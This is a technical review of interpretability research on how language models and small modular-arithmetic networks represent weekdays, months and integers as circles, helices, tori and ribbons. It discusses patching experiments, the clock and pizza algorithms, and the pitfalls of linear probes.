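If the circle represented time continuously, Monday evening would lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues plotted layer-30 activations of Mistral for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early points shifted towards Sunday and the late points towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

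*Spokes, not a Ring* reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but gives good reasons to doubt that reading. Explicit clock times shifted the points by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as far. To test whether the model uses the shift, the paper moved the Wednesday activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane.

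Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps between them on the circle either. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" gave activations that stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. For weekday names, the evidence now favours seven separate states arranged in a circle over a continuous ring. The paper did not test words like "weekend", which landed between two days in Mistral.

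### How the model gets from the start to the answer

A model that represents weekdays as points on a circle could add two days to Monday by rotating Monday's point two-sevenths of the way around. Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might be doing something like this, using trigonometry in the late layers, because they also found a circle for the answer. They fitted and subtracted the parts of the activation that depended only on the starting day or only on the duration, and at layer 25 of Mistral the remainder formed a very clear circle of answers. An ordinary PCA plot of the last token did not show this circle.

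Later work has revised this part of the account for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) repeated the circular probing and confirmed the circle at the token for the starting day or month. But the model combines the two inputs at layer 18 of the last token, and the probes could not reliably find a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25. The paper's interventions indicate that the model turns "six months after August" into the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14, and only then converts 14 into February. The late circle in Mistral may likewise store the answer after the model has worked it out, though nobody has shown this. For Llama, explaining calendar arithmetic therefore requires explaining how the model adds ordinary numbers such as 6 and 8.

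### Fitting a helix to whole numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 problems $a + b$ with both numbers from 0 to 99, so that every number and answer is a single token. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They did most of their detailed analysis on GPT-J because its multilayer perceptrons are simpler.

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 359 and looked for repeating patterns in the activations after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each period is present, had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 is somewhat fragile, as it vanished when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. The first principal component also rose almost linearly with the number up to 99, with a break at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

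To combine both patterns, they modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T,$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

The matrix $C$ sets the direction and size of each component. It was fitted by linear regression after PCA had reduced the activations to 100 dimensions. The full version has nine functions: a linear term, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sine with period 2, $\sin(\pi a)$, is zero for every whole number and so contributes nothing. The "circle" of period 2 is therefore just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

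A curve with this many terms could fit the activations well and still miss what the model uses, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fit by patching. They ran the model on a problem with a different first number, $a' + b$, replaced the activation for $a'$ with the fitted activation for $a$, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer to $a + b$. They compared the helix with the true activation, the first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the best layer for each in GPT-J.

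| Task | True activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $x - a = 0$, find $x$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

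For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the true activation, more than PCA does with the same number of dimensions. This is a strong result because PCA uses the directions along which the activations vary most. The circles alone recover 82%, so the line that makes the shape a helix adds little. On three of the other tasks, the helix does worse than PCA, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that it may miss some of the structure in number representations.

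Their controls address the worry that a curve as flexible as a helix could fit almost anything. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, while one fitted to 80% of the numbers in the correct order still beat PCA on the remaining 20%. They also fitted a helix with 100 as its only period to all numbers that don't end in 3, then projected the missing numbers into the same space. These landed roughly where they should; 93, for example, fell between 89 and 95. Deleting the helix's dimensions from GPT-J hurt addition about as much as deleting the entire activation.

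### Working out 6 + 8 on the circles

On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ is at an angle of $360n/T$ degrees. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles and dropping any full turns. Here is 6 + 8 on each of the four circles.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | remainder 4 when divided by 5 |
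| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | last digit 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | last two digits 14 |

The sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 can take 199 values, from 0 to 198. Of these, 100 are even, 39 leave remainder 4 when divided by 5, and only 20 meet both conditions (4, 14, 24 and so on up to 194). The period-10 circle gives the same 20, because a number's remainders for 2 and 5 determine its last digit. The model therefore cannot distinguish 14 from 4 or 24 using only periods 2, 5 and 10, however precisely it stores them. Adding the period-100 circle leaves only 14 and 114, and choosing between those requires the linear component or some other information about size.

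Feucht and colleagues observed this last ambiguity in Llama 3.1 8B. When they copied the model's internal sum for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the probabilities of 14 and 114 both rose. They suggest that calendar problems never require the model to represent the hundreds, since the sums are always small.

The period-100 circle comes close to identifying the answer by itself, but the small circles add tolerance to noise. On the period-100 circle, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 1.8 degrees is enough to confuse them. On the period-10 circle they are 36 degrees apart, and on the period-2 circle they are on opposite sides. Once the small circles have fixed the last digit, the period-100 circle only has to separate 14 from 4 and 24, so it can tolerate errors of up to 18 degrees. Feucht and colleagues observed the effect of the smallest period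 when they switched off just two neurons in Llama that track whether the sum is odd or even. Probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours with the wrong parity.

Addition is prone to error when numbers are represented only by positions along a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and then did addition by adding positions along it. For sums below 100, fewer than 20% of the results were closest to the right answer, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

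GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in another 27.9%, so the last digit is usually right. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for failures to carry and found no sign of them. They attribute the errors to the final step, because GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers exactly 10 away from the correct one also score highly.

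### Addition as a rotation in GPT-J

Adding angles in this way is known as the Clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had proposed it in 2023 for small networks trained on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J runs a version of it in four stages:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
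3. Multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$.
4. Multilayer perceptrons in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The best evidence for the third stage is that, at some layers, a nine-parameter helix for $a + b$ described the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did, again judged by patching. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads produced 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Of those 20, eleven mainly carry the helices for $a$ and $b$, five write the helix for $a + b$ towards the output, and four do some of both. Patching 11 of the 28 multilayer perceptrons was enough to produce 95% of the effect of patching them all.

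They also modelled individual neurons. For each important neuron, they fitted the input it receives on the problem $a + b$ with

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\,t + \sum_{t}\sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right),$$

where $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, $T$ runs over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the $c$ and $d$ are constants of that neuron. With about 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, running on these fitted inputs and the rest held at their averages, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the same neurons' true inputs. Before layer 19, the fits relied mainly on the terms in $a$ and $b$, and from layer 19 on they relied more on $a + b$, which matches the proposed stages.

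The step in the middle is missing. To turn two angles into their sum, a network needs something like

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses such identities but could not isolate the computation. They showed that helices for $a$ and $b$ go in and a helix for $a + b$ comes out, which is good evidence for the representation and only indirect evidence for the algorithm. Small networks can learn a rival method with the same inputs and outputs, the "Pizza" algorithm.

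The evidence is also weaker outside GPT-J. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching in the helix for $a$ worked well, but patching in the helix for $a + b$ had less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its multilayer perceptrons include an extra multiplication.

Later work supports the periods better than the details of the algorithm. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition in Llama 3.1 8B and reliably recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used those probes to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the probes were not trained on any of these. They had to amplify the changes tenfold, which they interpret as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also treats periodic components in number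 embeddings as an established finding for pretrained models, and examines why such different models learn them.

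## Tori in arithmetic networks and in pretrained language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in GPT-J that adds two angles. This step is easier to study in small networks that only do *modular* addition. These networks receive two integers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $n-1$ and output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $n$. For $n = 59$ there are only $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible inputs, so researchers can run all of them and examine every neuron. The best evidence for tori comes from these networks, and the evidence in pretrained language models is much weaker.

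### Addition as a map from a torus to a circle

Put $a$ on a unit circle at the angle $u = 2\pi a/n$ and $b$ on another at $v = 2\pi b/n$. The pair is then a point in four dimensions,

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = (\cos u,\ \sin u,\ \cos v,\ \sin v).$$

Since $a$ and $b$ vary independently and every combination occurs, the 3,481 pairs form a grid that covers a torus. None of the reservations about a single number on two circles apply here. The angle-sum identities turn this torus into a circle:

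$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v, \qquad \sin(u+v) = \cos u\sin v + \sin u\cos v.$$

In terms of the four coordinates, the point on this circle is

$$y_1 = x_1x_3 - x_2x_4, \qquad y_2 = x_2x_3 + x_1x_4.$$

The squares of the two new coordinates add up to $(x_1^2+x_2^2)(x_3^2+x_4^2) = 1$, so the result always lies on the unit circle. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because subtracting $n$ from the sum removes a full turn and leaves the point where it was. For example, with $n = 59$, 40 is at 244.1 degrees and 30 is at 183.1 degrees. Their angles add up to 427.1 degrees, or 67.1 after removing a full turn. This is the position of 11, the remainder when 70 is divided by 59.

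Raising $a$ by one and lowering $b$ by one leaves the sum unchanged, so the 59 pairs with a given sum form a closed diagonal loop on the torus. The map shrinks each loop to one point of the output circle. No linear map can do this, because the formula multiplies coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that networks trained on modular addition all approximate this map.

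The proposal assumes that the networks place numbers on circles, an arrangement they have to learn. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, tracked this learning with persistent homology for $n$ = 113, 149 and 197. Their networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. In a transformer with $n = 197$, the persistence of the most prominent loop in the token embeddings stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network began to generalise. When the researchers scrambled a fifth or more of the training labels, the network did not generalise within the 60,000 training steps.

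A trained network usually has several circles, each with its own *frequency* $f$, on which $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi f a/n$. When $n$ is prime, the numbers occupy all $n$ positions on the circle for every frequency from 1 to $n-1$, in a different order for each frequency. Having several circles complicates the result of Tang and colleagues, because 197 numbers on two or more circles can spread over a torus, just as the numbers from 0 to 83 did with periods 7 and 12. They counted pieces and loops but not voids, so their results support a loop but don't rule out a torus.

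### The clock and the pizza

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that networks learn two different algorithms from these same circles, depending on their attention. In the *clock* algorithm, the attention layer computes the sum of the angles and outputs $(\cos(u+v), \sin(u+v))$. In the *pizza* algorithm, it simply adds the two vectors. A standard identity shows where the resulting points lie:

$$(\cos u + \cos v,\ \sin u + \sin v) = 2\cos\tfrac{u-v}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{u+v}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{u+v}{2}\right).$$

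The points fill a disc. All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through its centre, so a later layer can find the answer from the line a point is on. A point's distance from the centre depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. The distance is 2 when they are equal and, for $n = 59$, only about 0.05 when they are almost opposite on the circle. The lines are close together near the centre, so a small error there can change the answer. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are almost opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

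A pizza network should therefore give the correct answer a higher score when $a$ and $b$ are close on the circle, whereas in a clock network their distance should make no difference. According to Zhong and colleagues, networks with fixed, uniform attention learned the pizza algorithm, and networks with learned attention could learn the clock algorithm. This counts against the *universality* hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar mechanisms. If changing the attention layer can produce a different addition algorithm, an explanation of one network might not apply to another.

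### The first layer in 703 networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this claim on four architectures, all with $n = 59$. They report 703 networks with one hidden layer in total in the main text, but 703 for each architecture in the appendix.

| Architecture | How it combines $a$ and $b$ | Earlier interpretation | First-layer shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | Adds the two embeddings | None | Disc |
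| Attention 0.0 | Uniform attention | Pizza | Disc |
| Attention 1.0 | Learned attention | Clock | Disc |
| MLP-Concat | Places the embeddings side by side | None | Torus |

They grouped neurons by frequency instead of interpreting them one at a time. For each neuron, they recorded its input (before the nonlinearity) for all 3,481 pairs in a 59 × 59 table, then used a two-dimensional Fourier transform of the table to find the neuron's main frequency. Neurons with the same main frequency form a group. In a group of 100 neurons, for example, each pair $(a,b)$ is a point in 100 dimensions, and they asked what shape the 3,481 points make.

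The answer depends on how each neuron combines the two numbers. The input to a first-layer neuron is approximately

$$N(a,b) = \cos(u + \phi_L) + \cos(v + \phi_R),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are now the angles at the group's frequency, and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are two constants of the neuron, its *phases*. Suppose the two phases are equal in every neuron. Then

$$N(a,b) = (\cos u + \cos v)\cos\phi - (\sin u + \sin v)\sin\phi,$$

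and the whole group carries only two quantities, which are the coordinates of the pizza disc. If the phases vary independently instead, the neurons mix $\cos u$, $\sin u$, $\cos v$ and $\sin v$ in different proportions, and the group carries all four coordinates of the torus. The clock's circle cannot appear here at all, because it requires products and $N$ contains none.

The disc and the torus are two ends of a range. If the phases differ only slightly, but by different amounts in different neurons, the points still form a torus, but one so flat that in practice it would be hard to tell from a disc.

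In MLP-Add and both attention architectures, two principal components explained more than 99% of a group's variance, and the points formed a disc. The two attention networks came from Zhong and colleagues' published models, so even an original "clock" network had the disc associated with "pizza" networks. In MLP-Concat, four components shared the variance about equally, as expected for a torus.

The *torus distance* measures how far a neuron's two phases are from being equal. A neuron's input is largest at the pair $(a,b)$ where both cosines peak, so the position of this maximum gives the two phases. If they are equal, the maximum lies on the diagonal $a = b$. The torus distance is the number of steps from the maximum to the diagonal on a 59 × 59 grid that wraps around at the edges. In MLP-Add, the maxima lay on the diagonal. In the attention networks they were somewhat off it, and in MLP-Concat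 they were spread broadly over the grid. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared these distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.07 between the two attention architectures, 0.30 and 0.39 between MLP-Add and each of these two, and 0.57 to 0.95 between MLP-Concat and the other three.

They also trained networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random seeds for each, and estimated Betti numbers at every layer. In the first layer, MLP-Concat had the Betti numbers of a torus (1, 2, 1), while the other three mostly had those of a disc (1, 0, 0). From the second layer on, those three had the Betti numbers of either a disc or a circle, and MLP-Concat changed directly from those of a torus to those of a circle.

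The discs reported for the final outputs are probably rings whose holes were too small for persistent homology to detect. Pairs near the centre of the first-layer disc activate the neurons only weakly, so their outputs fall closer to the middle and thicken the circle into a broad ring with a small hole. The evidence for the first-layer discs is stronger, because the principal components and the formula for the neurons both indicate a disc.

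The two attention architectures aren't quite the same, however. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in the two embeddings. On that measure, the discrepancy between the two attention architectures was 0.78, and each differed from MLP-Add by more than that. They conclude in the appendix that the attention networks are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the main text that these networks are nearly the same as MLP-Add. A few neurons in the learned-attention networks also respond to $a+b$ directly, as the clock requires. The statement that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" is therefore somewhat too strong, although the disc clearly dominates the first layer.

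Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four architectures compute the same map from the torus to the circle in different ways. This is right as a description of the task, because any network that embeds both numbers on circles starts with a torus of possible inputs. But only MLP-Concat clearly keeps the torus as an internal representation. The other three add or average the embeddings first, so no neuron receives them separately. MLP-Concat has to learn the circles and how to get from the torus to the answer, but the torus itself follows almost automatically from placing the two circles side by side, since the product of two circles is a torus by definition.

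### One number on a torus in modular multiplication

In modular multiplication, a torus can arise from a single number. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to output the remainder when $a \times b$ is divided by $n$, for $n$ = 113, 143, 154 and 165. They report toroidal patterns in the token embeddings.

Multiplication modulo $n = 165 = 3 \times 5 \times 11$ shows where a torus could come from. Forty numbers below 165 are divisible by 3 but not by 5 or 11, and each has a different pair of remainders modulo 5 and 11. The four nonzero remainders modulo 5 are all powers of 2 modulo 5, so multiplying two of them adds their exponents, which start again after four steps. The same holds modulo 11, except that the exponents start again after ten steps. Each of the 40 numbers therefore has a position on a circle of four points and another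 on a circle of ten. Every combination of positions occurs exactly once, and multiplying two numbers adds their positions on both circles.

For example, 12 leaves remainders 2 and 1, so its exponents are 1 and 0. The number 156 leaves remainders 1 and 2, so its exponents are 0 and 1. Their product, 1,872, leaves 57 when divided by 165. The remainders of 57 are 2 and 2, so its exponents are 1 and 1.

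Chen and colleagues divided the numbers into classes according to which factors they share with $n$, ordered each class by positions of this kind, and applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings. For the 40 numbers above, 7 of 39 possible frequencies explained 96.8% of the variance. For the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165, 8 of 79 explained 97.0%. In one neuron they examined, two classes also had the same frequencies along the circle of ten they share, so the network seems to build the larger classes out of shared circles.

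The evidence for the torus itself is less rigorous. It consists of three-dimensional PCA plots, which Chen and colleagues describe as qualitative and not as primary evidence. The patterns recur for every modulus and from different random starting weights. Across ten seeds per modulus, the strongest frequencies changed but the division into classes remained. The embeddings in these runs needed between 7 and 14 principal components to reach 95% of their variance, with averages close to 10, so a plot of three components leaves out much of the shape. The paper contains no Betti numbers.

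The results for $n = 113$ are a further reason for caution. Because 113 is prime, the 112 nonzero numbers form a single cycle under multiplication, so the task doesn't require a second independent angle. A toroidal pattern could still appear if the network stored one angle at several frequencies. For the other three moduli, the algebra and the Fourier results make a torus plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the representation's loops and voids.

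### Comparing shapes in pretrained models

Ordinary addition in a language model could also produce a torus. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J copies the helices for both numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the last token. The last digits of $a$ and $b$ vary independently, so if their period-10 circles end up in separate planes, the activations at the last token contain a torus with 100 grid points, one for each pair of last digits.

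Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, looked for shapes in the representations at the equals sign of problems such as "23+17=". They tested GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and on 3,023 multiplications whose answers are single tokens. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved, from 77% of the additions for Pythia to 99.6% for Llama. At five layers of each model, they studied 108 quantities, including the two numbers, their digits, the carries and the digits of the answer.

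For each quantity, they found the directions along which the average activations for its different values vary more than chance would predict. They then projected the activations onto these directions and tested which of seven curves fitted them best. The curves were therefore fitted to activations, not probe weights. In the table, $v$ is the value of the quantity, $s$ is $v$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\omega = 2\pi/T$ for a period $T$.

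| Shape | Coordinates | Comparisons in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth baseline | $s,\ s^2,\ s^3$ | 13 |
| Line | $s$ | 0 |
| Circle | $\cos\omega v,\ \sin\omega v$ | 4 |
| Helix | $\cos\omega v,\ \sin\omega v,\ s$ | 2 |
| "Torus" | The circle's two coordinates at one frequency, $\omega_1$, and again at another, $\omega_2$ | 230 |
| Concentric | A circle with a fixed drift in its radius | 0 |
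| Ribbon | The helix's three coordinates, plus $s\cos\omega v$ and $s\sin\omega v$ | 1,208 |

A *ribbon*, a helix whose radius grows or shrinks steadily with the value, came first in 83% of the 1,457 comparisons, mostly for quantities that span the full range, such as the two numbers and their sum. The "torus" did best for single digits, including the last digit of a sum in GPT-J and Pythia. In Llama without preprocessing, the ribbon won for every main quantity that received a verdict. The comparisons overlap heavily because the same quantity appears at five layers and under three kinds of preprocessing, so the number of wins is not a count of separate discoveries.

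The ranking uses the *marginal likelihood*, which averages the probability of the data over all the ways of rotating, stretching or flattening a shape in the activation space, with weights fixed in advance. Extra coordinates lower this score unless they improve the fit enough, so the ribbon did not win merely because it has five coordinates. A shape counted as selected if the natural logarithm of its score exceeded the baseline's by at least 5, a factor of about 150 in the score itself. For the main quantities, the median lead in the best-supported comparisons was 10,866 on the same log scale. Leads this large are possible because thousands of problems each add to the log score. A large lead shows that a curve fits better than the baseline, but it does not show that the curve fits well.

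The choice of candidates matters more, because the only helix on the list has a single period, whereas the generalised helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark has four. The ribbon outperformed the simple helix but was not tested against the generalised one. Kumar and colleagues see their result as a refinement of the helix account.

### A curve drawn on a torus

The "torus" in this comparison has two periods, but a single value $v$ determines both angles, so the shape is a curve on a torus, like the one traced by a single number on two circles. Kumar and colleagues explain in their methods that they name the torus and the ribbon after the surfaces on which the curves lie. Their abstract and results call the shape a torus without this explanation.

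For a digit from 0 to 9, the curve may even be open. The method estimates a period $T$ and then tries pairs of periods chosen from $T$, $2T$, $3T$ and $T/2$. If $T$ is 10, the digits trace a single closed curve for the pair with periods 10 and 5. For the pair with periods 20 and 30, they cover less than half of one circle and less than a third of the other, so they trace an open arc. The published score averages over all six pairs, so even when the "torus" wins, we can't tell which of these curves the activations follow.

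A better reading is that the digits need a second period. This agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that numbers have components of period 5 as well as 10 in the same three models. The "torus" is the only shape on the list with two independent periods, so it will fit such data well.

The controls don't change this conclusion. Kumar and colleagues shuffled the values 10,000 times to check the best-supported shapes, repeated the comparison with different settings, and tested the fitted curves on held-out problems. These checks guard against mistaking noise for a pattern, but none of them tests whether two angles vary independently, which distinguishes a torus from a curve.

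Some of the quantities analyzed were well suited to testing for a torus. One combines the last digits of $a$ and $b$, and all 100 combinations occur. However, the analysis encodes each combination as a single number, ten times the first digit plus the second. A candidate torus would need periods of about 100 and 10 to give each digit its own full circle, but the analysis tries periods that differ by a factor of six at most. The activations could therefore have contained a real torus of digit pairs that the analysis did not test for.

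Another of their tests asked whether a shape belongs to the quantity under study or to a related one. For each of 46 quantities, they removed the directions for the quantities it is calculated from and fitted the shape again. If the shape's lead over the baseline grew, they counted the shape as belonging to the quantity. This happened in only 253 of 1,330 cases, and never for the digits of an answer. A two-period curve for the last digit of a sum may therefore largely reflect the digits that were added. This is consistent with the model still holding the two original digits at the last token, but it is weaker evidence than finding the two angles themselves.

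This comparison therefore does not establish a torus in a pretrained model. Neither does Cormier's report on Qwen 2.5-0.5B, where the counts of loops and voids don't match a torus in any layer. Both concern activations, so they don't show what shapes probe weights or the queries and keys of attention heads might form. Rotary position encoding does put token positions on a product of circles, but that is part of the model's design, and again a single number, the position, sets all the angles.

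Testing GPT-J directly for a torus would be fairly simple. Each pair of last digits occurs in 100 of the 10,000 addition problems, so averaging the representations for each pair gives 100 points with much less noise. If the points form a torus, the two digits should lie on circles in independent planes, and the Betti numbers should be 1, 2, 1. Shuffling the digit labels would check the fit of the two circles but not the Betti numbers, which don't depend on labels. The natural comparison for the Betti numbers is the same model with random weights.

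## How shapes are extracted with probes

Researchers use linear probes to look for shapes in two ways. One is to choose a shape in advance, such as a circle for the months, and train a probe to map each activation to the right point on it. The other is to train a probe to tell the months apart, then check whether its twelve weight vectors form a shape. The first method can produce the chosen shape even when the activations don't have it. The second avoids that problem, but the shape of the weight vectors can differ from the shape of the activations.

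### Reading coordinates off activations

To place the months on a circle, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect activations $x_i$ for every month at one layer, from many prompts.
2. Give each activation a target $y_i = (\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12}, \sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12})$, where $m$ is its month.
3. Find the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ that minimise $\sum_i \|Ax_i + b - y_i\|^2 + \lambda\|A\|^2$, where the last term penalises large weights.
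4. Apply $A$ and $b$ to activations left out of the fit, and measure how close they land to their targets.

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the targets' variance that the predictions explain. A perfect fit scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Circular probes on number tokens work the same way but use a remainder instead of the month.

A good fit to the training data is weak evidence of a circle, because activations have many dimensions. If 188 points have 128 random coordinates each, a linear fit will explain on average 68% of the variance in any target, whether it is a sphere, a torus or random noise. With 8 coordinates per point, it would explain about 4%.

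Testing on *held-out values* guards against this. The researcher leaves out every prompt about March, fits the probe to the other eleven months, and checks whether it places March between February and April. Leaving out only a few prompts for each month is a weaker test, since a probe can learn twelve unrelated month directions and map each to its assigned point. The probe would then succeed on new prompts even if the researcher had scrambled the assigned order.

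*Shuffled labels* expose that failure. The researcher assigns the months to points on the circle at random and repeats the fit. If the scrambled circle does as well on new prompts as the calendar circle, the probe has shown only that the model distinguishes the months. Fitting *rival shapes* tests whether a line or an open arc matches the held-out data as well as the circle does.

### Treating probe weights as points

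The other procedure starts with a classifier:

1. Divide the quantity into classes and train a probe with one weight vector $w_k$ and, usually, one constant $b_k$ per class.
2. Subtract the average weight vector from each one. Adding the same vector to all of them changes no prediction of a softmax classifier, so their common part is arbitrary.
3. Fill a table with the cosine similarity of every pair, $G_{jk} = w_j\cdot w_k / (\|w_j\|\,\|w_k\|)$.
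4. Find the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$ of this table and their eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, u_3$, and plot class $k$ at $(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,u_1(k),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,u_2(k),\ \sqrt{\lambda_3}\,u_3(k))$.

If one probe were trained for each month and the twelve weight vectors were evenly spaced around a circle, the table of cosine similarities between them would contain 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months three apart and −1 for opposite months. Two of the table's eigenvalues would be 6, and the other ten would be zero. Anthropic researchers trained a similar family of probes for the number of characters in a line of text.

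Uneven scatter in the activations can distort this arrangement. Suppose the average activations for the months lie on a circle of radius 1, at $\mu_k = (\cos\theta_k, \sin\theta_k)$. Individual activations scatter around these averages with a variance of 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. If the scatter is Gaussian and all months are equally common, the log-probability that $x$ belongs to month $k$ is

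$$x^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \text{terms that are the same for every month},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the scatter. The best weight vectors are therefore

$$w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\cos\theta_k,\ \sin\theta_k\right).$$

They lie on an ellipse with axes in the ratio 4 to 1, because the best probe relies less on the noisier axis. The cosine similarities change too. In this table, brackets show the values for the class averages.

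| | December | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 1 | 0.40 (0.87) | 0.14 (0.50) | 0 (0) |
| January | | 1 | 0.97 (0.87) | 0.92 (0.50) |
| February | | | 1 | 0.99 (0.87) |

A researcher who saw only these similarities might conclude that the model represents December as quite unlike January, and February as almost identical to March. The table doesn't show the ellipse either, because cosine similarity ignores length. A plot made from the table puts the months back on a circle, but with January to May crowded into 47 degrees.

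A strong penalty on large weights during training also affects the shape. It makes the weight vectors point towards the class averages, almost regardless of the scatter, so the ellipse becomes rounder. Researchers who want to know the shape of the activations can avoid the problem by plotting the class averages directly.

### A probe for the mean of a distribution

Sarfati and colleagues compared the two kinds of shape in Llama-3.2-1B, using the lists of random integers described earlier. The model needed about 100 integers before its predictions matched the distribution the integers were drawn from. The activations followed a smooth curve as the mean ranged from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100.

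At every layer, they trained a classifier to identify which of nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, a list had. Its accuracy on the held-out 20% of the data rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15. They did not give the classifier the order of the means, yet the similarity between weight vectors fell smoothly as the means moved apart. They could also approximate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400. They use an earlier term, *linear field probe*, for a family of probes that varies smoothly in this way. The order therefore comes from the activations, an advantage over a probe trained to output a line or a curve.

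Another of their tests for curvature is less convincing, because a straight line would give the same result. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse and worse on pairs further along, such as 400 and 450. A boundary near 325 puts both 400 and 450 on the same side, so accuracy falls to chance unless the researcher moves the boundary for each pair. The plots of activations and the steering experiments are better evidence that the curve bends.

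A helicoid, a surface shaped like a spiral ramp, illustrates the distinction between encoding a value and reading it out. If an activation's class depends only on its position along one straight axis, parallel planes separate the classes. All the probe's weight vectors then lie on a single line, even though the surface twists through three dimensions.

In Llama, a few directions accounted for most of the variation among the weight vectors. The number of directions needed grew from layer to layer, then dropped at the last. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may encode more features. But probe weights also depend on scatter and penalties, so this trend does not necessarily reflect a change in how the model encodes the mean.

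The weight vectors were still useful for steering. Adding the difference between the vectors for 700 and 300 made the predicted spread too large, as straight-line steering between average activations had. Steering along the smooth path through the weight vectors kept the spread near its target, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

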